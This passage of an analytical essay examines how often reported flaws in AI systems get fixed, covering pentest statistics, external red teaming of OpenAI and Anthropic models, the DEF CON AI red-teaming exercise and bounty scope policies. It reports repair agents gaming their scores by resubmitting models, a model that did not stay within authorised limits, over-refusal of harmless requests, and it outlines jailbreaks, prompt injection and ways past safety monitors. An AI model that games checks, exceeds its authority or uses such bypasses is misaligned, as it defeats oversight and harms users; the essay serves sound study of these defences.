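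Even when the weakness is in the model, the customer can often limit the damage. Cobalt describes a fraud-detection system whose model revealed personal data and the layout of a customer database when testers manipulated its prompts. The remedy included restricting the data the model could read. Whether this counts as a fix depends on how the tester worded the finding. The company can close a finding worded as "the model reveals customers' data", but "the model follows hidden instructions" stays open.

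Unclear ownership could explain some of the neglect. The security team may expect the AI engineers to fix a chatbot's flaws, and the engineers may expect the model's supplier to do it. Cobalt reports that security teams often join AI projects late and lack the expertise to fix what the testers find. It recommends that managers set clear mandates. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mainly Cobalt's own experience and a survey in which 36% of respondents said that demand for generative AI had outpaced their security team.

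The testers may also have overrated the flaws. They rated 32% of AI findings as serious, compared with 12% of findings overall. AI applications may be that much worse, or testers may rate unfamiliar kinds of flaws more harshly. In one case, they got a tutoring chatbot to discuss human reproduction with students. Companies might disagree about whether this is an emergency or a minor problem. If the testers labelled many minor findings as serious, that alone would lower the fix rate for "serious" flaws.

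Poor findings would have the same effect, but readers can't identify them from the published data because Cobalt's testers judge the validity of their own work. In Project Glasswing, outside firms at least reviewed the findings.

The age of the tests also accounts for part of the gap. AI tests are newer than most of Cobalt's other tests, so censoring lowers their fix rate more.

The published totals are evidence against one explanation, that Cobalt's customers are simply bad at repairs, because customers fix most serious API flaws (assuming that similar companies buy both kinds of test). The totals can't distinguish between the other explanations, but Cobalt could probably learn more from the data on its platform. The reasons customers give for accepting a risk would show how often they blame a supplier, and failed retests would show how often they tried a repair that didn't work. If customers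 fixed SQL injection less often in AI applications than elsewhere, that would suggest unclear ownership or neglect, because the repair is the same. Cobalt could also compare customers that rent a model with those that host their own, which 36% of the survey's respondents said they do. An outside reviewer would be needed to test the severity ratings or the quality of the findings.

### More fixes, longer repair times

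The fix rate for serious AI flaws rose from 21% to 38%, but the reported time to fix one also rose, from 19 days to 36. An executive who saw only the fix times would conclude that the teams had become slower.

This can happen without any repair slowing down. Suppose customers receive 100 findings each year. In the first year, they fix only the 21 easy ones, in an average of 19 days, or 399 days in total. In the second year, they fix 38, and the 21 easy ones again take 19 days on average. For all 38 to average 36 days, the total has to be 1,368 days, so the other 17 repairs must have taken 969 days, or 57 days each on average. The average covers only closed findings, so it rose when customers fixed 17 flaws that they would previously have left open.

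The calculation assumes that both figures are means. Cobalt's report on language models calls the 19 days a mean, but Brinkley calls both figures medians. If 21 of the 38 repairs took exactly 19 days, the median would be 19 however long the other 17 took. For the median to reach 36, at least 19 repairs would have to take 36 days or more. Only 17 of the repairs are new, so at least two of those 19 would have to be among the first 21.

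Brinkley thinks teams fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and then moved on to harder ones, which required redesigning the application, working with a supplier or retraining the model. The figures fit this account, but they would also fit if customers had not changed their behavior. Both reports include AI tests from before 2025. A flaw that took 60 days to repair could have been open when Cobalt collected the data for the first report and closed by the second, which would raise both the fix rate and the average repair time. Or repairs of every kind may have become slower. Repair times broken down by type of flaw and by the date of the report would help show which happened.

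### Half-life

To avoid this problem, Cyentia compares organisations by the half-life of their serious findings, the time it takes to fix half of them. It uses survival analysis, which includes findings that are still open. For each day after a report, the analysts calculate what share of the findings still open and under observation were closed that day. They combine these daily shares into a curve showing what share of findings remains open over time. A finding reported 20 days ago and still open counts as open for those 20 days and then drops out of the calculation, rather than being ignored or treated as never fixed.

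Suppose one customer fixes two of its ten findings, both on day five, and never fixes the rest. A second customer fixes one every three days until it has fixed all ten. The average repair time is five days for the first customer and 16.5 for the second, so the first looks faster even though it left eight flaws open. The second customer does better on half-life, the time it takes to fix half of the findings, because it reached that point on day 15 and the first never did.

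In Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, Baker reports that customers took 67 days to resolve the findings they resolved, but that the half-life of all findings was 3.2 years because customers never resolved more than half of them. For serious findings, the half-life was 104 days. Only 38% of serious AI findings were resolved, so their half-life is probably also much longer than the reported 36 days, unless many of the open ones are very recent.

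The average repair time can be higher than the half-life, although Baker calls the average inherently too optimistic. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives a half-life of about 159 days for its own data and a mean repair time of about 183 days, since a few very slow repairs can raise a mean a great deal. The half-life doesn't show what happens to the slower half.

In the 2026 report, the best tenth of organisations had a half-life of 10 days or less for serious findings, and the worst tenth took 249 days. Some gap was inevitable, because Cyentia formed the two groups by sorting organisations by half-life. Cyentia Institute's *High Performance in a High-Risk Environment?* reports that the difference wasn't simply due to the best organisations having a smaller share of serious flaws. Both groups included organisations with low and high shares, and at one of the best, over 60% of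 the findings were serious. This suggests that half-life depends more on the customer than on the share of serious flaws the testers found.

Cobalt credits continuous testing with faster fixes. It says organisations with a continuous programme are 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that test occasionally or to satisfy a regulation. But Cobalt sells such programmes, and a company that takes security seriously might both buy one and fix its software quickly.

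### Who thinks the deadlines are met?

Most companies set deadlines for fixes. In a survey for the 2026 report, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met them, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the work agreed. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* adds that 77% of practitioners called the deadlines a real struggle, compared with 37% of executives.

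The survey had 450 respondents, half of them leaders and half practitioners. They didn't necessarily work for the same companies, so the difference between their answers doesn't prove that leaders misjudge their own staff. Leaders may also have been thinking mainly of the most critical flaws, which teams tend to fix first. But the test data fit the practitioners' answers better. The typical organisation takes 39 days to resolve a serious finding, and many aim for seven. Fix rates collected by questionnaire could therefore differ greatly depending on who answers, which is a good reason to prefer a record of retests.

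## Outside testing of frontier models: what developers count and what they change

Many of Cobalt's customers couldn't repair the weaknesses in their AI applications because the model belonged to a supplier. Suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain a model, add filters or decide not to release it, and they invite outsiders to look for its flaws. They also write the model's rules, so they decide which answers count as flaws. When a programmer at Facebook doubted one of Infer's warnings, a crash could settle the matter, but there is no similar test when an expert and a developer disagree about whether a model's answer about viruses was too detailed.

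### 16 of 179

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and runs programs for users. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it added the safeguards it reserves for models that can. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for the release, describes how 16 experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get past these safeguards. Each of their submissions came with a rubric for scoring the kinds of content that OpenAI considered dangerous.

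The experts made 110 submissions that they believed were unsafe and 69 that they thought were safe but worth a second look. Of these 179, 16 had rubric scores above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk, an acceptance rate of 9%. If all 16 were among the 110 that the experts believed were unsafe, which OpenAI doesn't specify, the rate for that group is 15%. The other 69 included 25 complaints that the model had refused harmless questions, a real fault that a threshold for dangerous content can't detect.

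Before the release, OpenAI either patched each of the 16 submissions or decided after a manual review that its rules allowed the content. It doesn't say how many it patched. A submission could evidently exceed the threshold and still be permitted, much as curl's team can agree that a report is accurate but decide that it isn't a vulnerability. Unlike curl, which publishes its discussions, OpenAI keeps its threshold private, so an outsider can't tell how many submissions a stricter company would have accepted. OpenAI has some reason to keep it private, because it leaves details that could help attackers out of the public card.

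The card gives no outcome for the other 163 submissions. OpenAI also turned difficult prompts from the campaign into a test for its models, a contribution by the experts that an acceptance rate doesn't count. Without any filters, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 88% of these prompts, compared with 78% for an earlier model, o4-mini. A month later, GPT-5's main reasoning model reached 92%.

### Which layer has to fail?

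For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack the model through its API for ten days. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Most of the reports contained some content that broke OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI judged that only three contained anything specific enough to be useful in developing a weapon. It said its monitor, a second model that checks answers before the user sees them, would have blocked those three.

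The acceptance rate for the 46 reports depends on what counts as a valid finding. It is over 50% if a report only has to show the model breaking a rule, 7% if it has to show the model giving useful help to an attacker, and, by OpenAI's account, zero if that help also has to get past the monitor. The experts' total time works out to about eight hours per report, or 127 hours for each of the three that showed useful help.

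OpenAI also applied the last standard to a larger group of testers. Users of Gray Swan, an online platform for red teamers, made 28,367 attempts against GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six distinct jailbreaks and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were rubric errors. The users found 277 flaws or six, depending on whether duplicates count. Even if the 60 had been a random sample, the review could have missed up to about a dozen reports that beat the monitor (at 95% confidence).

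Attackers face the whole system, which is a good reason to judge it as a whole, but the monitor makes mistakes. It caught 84% of the dangerous content on a test that OpenAI made deliberately hard, partly by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. A jailbreak that defeats the model's own training leaves the monitor as the main obstacle, so a report of one is a warning even if the monitor would have caught that example. In the card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concedes that relying on monitoring could be a single point of failure.

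FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, mostly found flaws that got past some of a model's defences but not all. It found three in 40 hours with ChatGPT agent. In 80 hours with GPT-5, it found several more, as well as a possible way past the whole monitoring system, though using it badly degraded the model's answers. OpenAI was still working on some of these flaws when it released GPT-5, so a count on release day would have recorded them as unfixed.

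OpenAI also decides what counts as success when it offers money. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked researchers for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. A prompt that worked on nine would be alarming but wouldn't meet the challenge. Invited experts usually have to accept such definitions, while testers in public exercises have disputed them openly.

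### What the government institutes found

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what two government bodies had found in their systems. One was Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the other was its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. In certain circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

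Part of the explanation is probably that these were traditional software vulnerabilities, which engineers can correct by changing code. CAISI also showed that they were worth fixing. At first it thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then bypassed those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI itself, and its demonstration worked about half the time. If CAISI had reported the vulnerabilities before doing this, OpenAI could reasonably have treated them as minor, as curl's team did with 36 of its 45 reports.

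UK AISI's work took longer. It began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether some led to no change at all.

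According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, seven of UK AISI's universal attacks, which work on a whole range of forbidden requests, succeeded against early versions of the system. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. By August, UK AISI had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's defences, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published that model's card. The fix rate for UK AISI's complete bypasses was therefore seven out of seven in the first card and zero out of one in the second, but only because OpenAI published the second card before it had finished the patch.

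OpenAI gave UK AISI help that criminals wouldn't have. It shared the text of its policies and the monitor's reasoning, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. According to OpenAI, anyone else developing the August jailbreak would have set off numerous alarms and eventually lost their account. The extra access may make such findings less realistic, but it partly makes up for the time that attackers will have, since a test lasts weeks and a released model may be in use for a year or more.

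By the end, UK AISI thought that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. The difficulty of finding a new attack is a better indicator of safety than the share of reports fixed, because it concerns attacks that nobody had reported yet. But that difficulty also depended on the testers. They had already used their easiest ideas, which would make the next attack harder to find, but they also knew the system better than in May, which would make it easier.

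Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives examples of changes but no totals. Anthropic patched one group of classifier weaknesses. In response to a universal jailbreak, it rebuilt its safeguard architecture, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. In a tally of fixes, the rebuild and a minor patch would each count as one. Anthropic was still using another jailbreak to improve its defences, so that finding would count as open even though it was already influencing the work.

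The institutes also have purposes that a fix rate can't measure. UK AISI says it does this work to help developers strengthen their systems and to give governments a better understanding of the risks. A report that OpenAI never acted on could still serve the second purpose.

Testers also need access early enough for the developer to act on their findings. Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI until after release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that this excludes the institute while Anthropic can still change the safeguards before launch. If fewer of the institute's findings lead to changes because of this timing, the drop won't reflect worse testing.

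### What a fix can be

Developers can't remove a bad behaviour from a model the way a programmer removes a null dereference by adding a check, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers set through training. They can only make it less likely, or harder to reach or exploit.

Retraining makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in 2026, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. In reality, some requests probably get through almost every time and others never do. The developer usually also decides how low the success rate has to be to count as a fix.

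Filters make dangerous answers harder to reach. They are quicker to update than the model, but they also block harmless conversations. On OpenAI's hard test, about 35% of what its monitor flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous content. A developer who tightens the filter after every report can have an excellent fix rate but end up with a model that refuses to help biology students.

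OpenAI monitors accounts for users who keep asking for dangerous material and bans them, which changes neither the model nor its answers. It tested this by sending two days of its own red teamers' conversations through the enforcement process, and its staff banned all the accounts that had been active. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent probing, which would give it time to notice. Monitoring is weaker against published attacks, because someone who copies one may set off far fewer alarms. OpenAI's response is to watch social media for such attacks and patch them quickly.

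A developer can also limit a model's features or who can use it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it turned off the agent's memory so that attackers couldn't use planted instructions to steal what it contained, and restricted what the agent's programs could download. OpenAI said it might revisit both decisions. A finding marked "fixed" in July could therefore become exploitable again if the feature returns. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations.

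Any of these measures may fail to stop variants of the reported attack. A classifier trained on the transcript in a red team's report may learn to recognise the transcript's wording, language or layout and miss the same request in another form. The retest for a verified fix therefore needs variants the developer hasn't seen, because the developer may have trained the classifier on any others.

ChatGPT agent resisted one form of attack better than Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, but did slightly worse on two closely related tests. OpenAI built the first test from situations its red teamers had found, in which a web page contained irrelevant instructions. The new model ignored them 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the version of Operator that ran on OpenAI's o3 model. In the other two tests, the instructions tried to steal data. ChatGPT agent resisted 78% of attacks in one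 and 67% in the other, compared with 80% and 75% for the same version of Operator. The tests left out the filters and other protections, so users were safer than these figures suggest.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods and then running new rounds of automated attacks. The old jailbreaks show whether a past flaw has come back, and the new attacks can reveal variants that the repairs missed. Once a developer has trained on the new attacks, they are no longer unseen, so the next test needs different ones. UK AISI and OpenAI worked in such rounds of attack and repair, and Microsoft described the same cycle in its January 2025 account of red teaming 100 products.

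### Ten failures and their repairs

Researchers can measure whether a repair fixes a flaw or only one example of it, at least for flaws that already have good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the repairs. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme and was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", meaning that researchers already understood the failures well. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had described a similar repair agent in *A3* in March.

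Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that a released model could plausibly have:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
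| Deception | States something under pressure that contradicts what it otherwise treats as true |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
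| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate AI monitor checked their code before each run.

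The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on a given benchmark:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so a method has to work on every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

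Anthropic reports that the final methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost all simulated conversations with an automated auditor. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, meaning it made the model slightly worse on the second. A developer who retested only the first kind of attack would have counted the problem as fixed.

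They repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams that each had a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen was close to zero. Some methods scored very well by making the model refuse nearly everything. On one benchmark, the methods rejected for excessive refusals had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. A retest therefore needs harmless requests as well as new attacks.

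Even with several benchmarks, higher scores stopped helping past a certain point. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues had the auditor test methods from different places on the leaderboard. A mid-ranked method gave almost all of the improvement that the best one did.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average.

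Anthropic's chart for deception compares the best of some 150 agent attempts, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of six researchers' ideas, which closed 20%. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, so the best researcher must have closed around two-thirds of the gap. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also somewhat exaggerates the winner's quality.

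The researchers faced a bigger disadvantage. They wrote one proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen such a result might have corrected it. Chen and colleagues therefore see this as a case for letting agents find promising methods that people can then refine, rather than as a direct comparison. That seems reasonable when an agent costs $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150. Chen and colleagues add that the 28 researchers may not have been the strongest in the field.

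Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts by agents to cheat among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Human teams can make the same mistake innocently. If a repaired chatbot fails a retest twice and then passes, the team may record only the pass.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the released Opus 4.8 had reached 72%. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same auditing tool that produced the score.

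If repairs become this cheap, developers may fix more of what red teams report, which would raise fix rates even if the testing had not improved. But the agents need a benchmark to work towards, and red teams are most valuable when they find failures that no benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues propose research into software that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Until such software exists, a person has to build the test before an agent can start on the repair.

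### A model that nobody released

Developers sometimes respond to a finding by withholding the model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In OpenAI's tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. No exercise in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey had led a developer to withhold a model.

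A fix rate would count this case as a failure. OpenAI accepted the finding but had not repaired the model, so the score is zero fixes from one finding, the same as if it had ignored the problem and released the model on schedule. If OpenAI later retrains and releases the model, the score rises to one out of one just as the public is first exposed to whatever the repair missed. If it abandons the model for a successor, the finding stays open permanently.

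It seems better to record a withheld or delayed release as a separate outcome, next to the fixes, than to count it as a fix. The withdrawal prevents harm to public users, but the flaw would still be in the model. OpenAI's own staff might go on using that model, and the same training could produce the same flaw in the next one. After Nasr and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could reveal its training data, Google released models with the same vulnerability.

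It would still be difficult to credit the testers, because a decision to hold back a model usually rests on many results, and a company can have undisclosed commercial reasons for a delay. In this case OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, so the decision is not evidence about the quality of outside red teams.

Testing can also support a decision to release a model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks on GPT-5 before its release. It concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, seriously mislead its developers or survive on its own outside their control. METR added that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed. Its work gave OpenAI and the public a reason to worry less about these dangers. The fix rate is undefined for a test like this, because the main conclusions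 contained nothing to repair.

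## The DEF CON flaw-reporting exercise: who decides what is a flaw

OpenAI judged its outside experts' reports against a threshold that it keeps private. In an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, the organisers instead gave participants a document describing what a language model was for and how well it should behave, and paid people who could show that the model didn't meet that standard.

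AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the conference, hosted the exercise. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that checks for harmful requests and answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports over two days. The organisers paid out $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives a slightly higher total of $7,850, paid to 48 people.

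### What counted as a flaw

The document was a model card, a summary that developers publish of a model's abilities and test results. Most cards list scores without stating what the model is for. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, from the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), argues that a model without a stated purpose can't have a reportable flaw, because users have nothing to judge its poor performance against. DSRI worked with the Allen Institute to add intended uses to OLMo's card. For the exercise, a flaw was unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design".

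Staff from the Allen Institute and DSRI's parent organisation, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, acting as a vendor. They asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* reduces these criteria to a simpler rule, under which participants get paid if the documentation changes. Volunteers helped participants improve their reports, and participants could appeal verdicts to independent experts.

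Few companies would be as willing to receive flaw reports as the organisers of this exercise were. They had deliberately made the model card's claims unrealistically ambitious, including a claim that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. They had also left gaps in the card, and the judges were ready to pay people who found them.

### One bad answer and a failure rate

Suppose the invented bank publishes a card for its chatbot, claiming that it refuses at least 95% of requests for investment advice. A tester asks where to put her savings, and the chatbot recommends a single mining company. The answer is bad, but it doesn't contradict the card, which allows up to one failure in 20.

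She then asks 200 varied questions, and the chatbot gives advice in response to 30. If the failure rate were 5%, she would expect about ten, and the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million, so the bank now has to change either the chatbot or the card.

If the bank had written only that the chatbot "helps customers with their finances and can make mistakes", the same 30 answers would not have contradicted that description. The bank could then have rejected the report, even though the chatbot and the tester's work were the same. A developer that publishes exact figures is therefore open to more valid reports than one that publishes a vague description. The DEF CON judges avoided this problem by also paying for reports of omissions, but a company that judges reports only against the text of its card doesn't have to do so.

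A failure rate can mislead too, because it depends on the questions. A dishonest tester could ask 1,000 questions and submit only the 200 with the worst responses. To prevent this, the DEF CON platform recorded every prompt and response. In spot checks, the judges found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. The organisers also encouraged participants to look for groups of people whom the model treats worse than average. This is worth doing, but someone who compares 20 groups will quite likely find one that looks worse by chance.

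### Friday's rules and Saturday's

Many participants came from computer security, where one working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most commonly because they gave a single example of a known kind of failure.

According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the judges then raised the full bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that made the model contradict its card. They reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, the judges then excluded them from the lower tier, so a single-prompt jailbreak that could earn $50 on Friday could earn nothing on Saturday. As at curl, the volume of reports had helped to make the acceptance criteria stricter.

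One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts and again when they excluded jailbreaks. He succeeded partly because the judges taught him, over several conversations, what they would accept. He then showed that he could systematically get past WildGuard, and earned $2,350, including two full bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

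They don't say how many reports the judges accepted, but the payments set some limits on the acceptance rate, which depends on whether any payment counts as acceptance or only a full bounty. If the 48 people were each paid for a different report, at least 24% of the 200 reports earned something. Full bounties were much rarer. If the higher total is right, $5,500 was left for the other 47 people after the engineer's winnings. If nobody received less than $50, that could cover at most seven more full bounties, for a total of nine, or under 5% of the reports.

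AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and model response. Dreadnode, the company that ran the testing platform, has posted a dataset from the event. A second panel could use such records to judge the same reports and see how often it agreed with the first panel.

Some jailbreaks may have worked only because of how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again, with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. The judges discovered this while processing reports, and the participants didn't know about it. An accurate report could therefore describe a weakness in the event's setup that wouldn't affect other users of OLMo and WildGuard.

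### A fix made of words

The prize for the best single submission went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. His first bounty was for a jailbreak that switched between Japanese, Korean and computer code. On the second day, the organisers required reports to be in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages, so the judges' knowledge limited what counted as a flaw.

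He then attacked the card instead of the model. The card didn't mention legal advice, so he posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", which doesn't exist. OLMo supplied a bill number and described the contents. He submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20, and he wrote 12 more. They then added a warning to the card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

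The judges' fix changed the model card but not the model, so OLMo could still have summarised the imaginary bill the next day. If a second person had reported the same behaviour, the judges could have rejected the report because the card now documented that limit.

McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat a known kind of harm, in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The warning could help users who read the card, but the paper has no evidence of how many do. An article in Tech Policy Press about a red-teaming challenge run by OpenAI calls for developers to disclose whether findings lead to "meaningful changes or merely documentation". Under the DEF CON rule for full bounties, a change to the documentation made a report acceptable, so acceptance and repair were the same event. McGregor and colleagues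 expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreak reports, but they give no results from a retest.

Developers usually document a model as general-purpose and then forbid individual uses as they prove unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues call denylisting. Under allowlisting, a developer states which uses it supports and treats all others as unsupported. This gives users clearer limits but leaves testers with less to report. McGregor and colleagues favour some combination of the two, and add that a developer who isn't prepared to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting it. This is sensible for a company without lawyers or doctors on staff, but it makes the number of valid findings depend on the expertise of the people who receive the reports.

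To reduce the judges' workload, they also recommend a template and examples of successful reports for testers, a way to label the model's answers as safe or unsafe, and a reputation system to screen out people whose claims don't match their data. They would keep a small reward for single examples, with limits, but build the process around systematic failures.

### The year before

AI Village had held a larger exercise at DEF CON in 2023, in which more than 2,200 people exchanged nearly 165,000 messages with language models. Participants scored by getting a model to misbehave once. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* mentions 21 challenges, including making a model invent a landmark or fail at a maths problem. Under the 2024 rules, most such successes would have earned no more than $50.

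The organisers' findings paper, which OODA Loop quotes, covers how eight models performed. No published record seems to link individual submissions to fixes, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a fix rate for the largest public red-teaming exercise of its time. Developers may still have used the conversations to improve their models.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with the finding

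The DEF CON judges wanted participants to succeed, but red teamers inside companies can't always count on that. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or closely with red teaming for generative AI, including employees, contractors and academic researchers. Eleven said red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four mentioned cases where it started just before release. By then, a serious finding can force an expensive redesign and delay the product.

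One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor had tested a weather forecasting system. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors connected to the AI, and generated fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought they could use the reports to promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. He said the managers wanted the blue team to win. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

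In both cases, the managers objected to the cost and embarrassment of dealing with the flaws, and the interviewee did not describe anyone disputing that the flaws were real. If the contractor's team had found the back door while engineers were still designing the system, the same report might well have led to a fix. Pressure from managers can also raise a fix rate if it leads the red team to leave out the flaws that are hardest to repair.

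The study can't show how common such pressure is. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through interviewees' contacts, more than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and most of the accounts come from the red team's side. The managers at the weather company might have given other reasons for stopping the test. Still, an outsider who saw only that the back door remained open could easily have concluded that the finding was poor.

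### Who writes the scope?

A developer can also refuse findings in advance, and for good reasons, by declaring a whole class of flaws out of scope. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each DEF CON report to a small peer review, and a company with millions of users can't review every odd answer that carefully. Some reported behaviour is also intended. A novelist who asks for a bigot's speech may want what the model gives her, and the DEF CON judges found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on what the user wanted it for.

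*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. Of these companies, 96 had no public channel for reports, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies included or excluded some common types of AI flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
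| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies excluded flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, and five because testers couldn't reproduce it reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as Cursor did with a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

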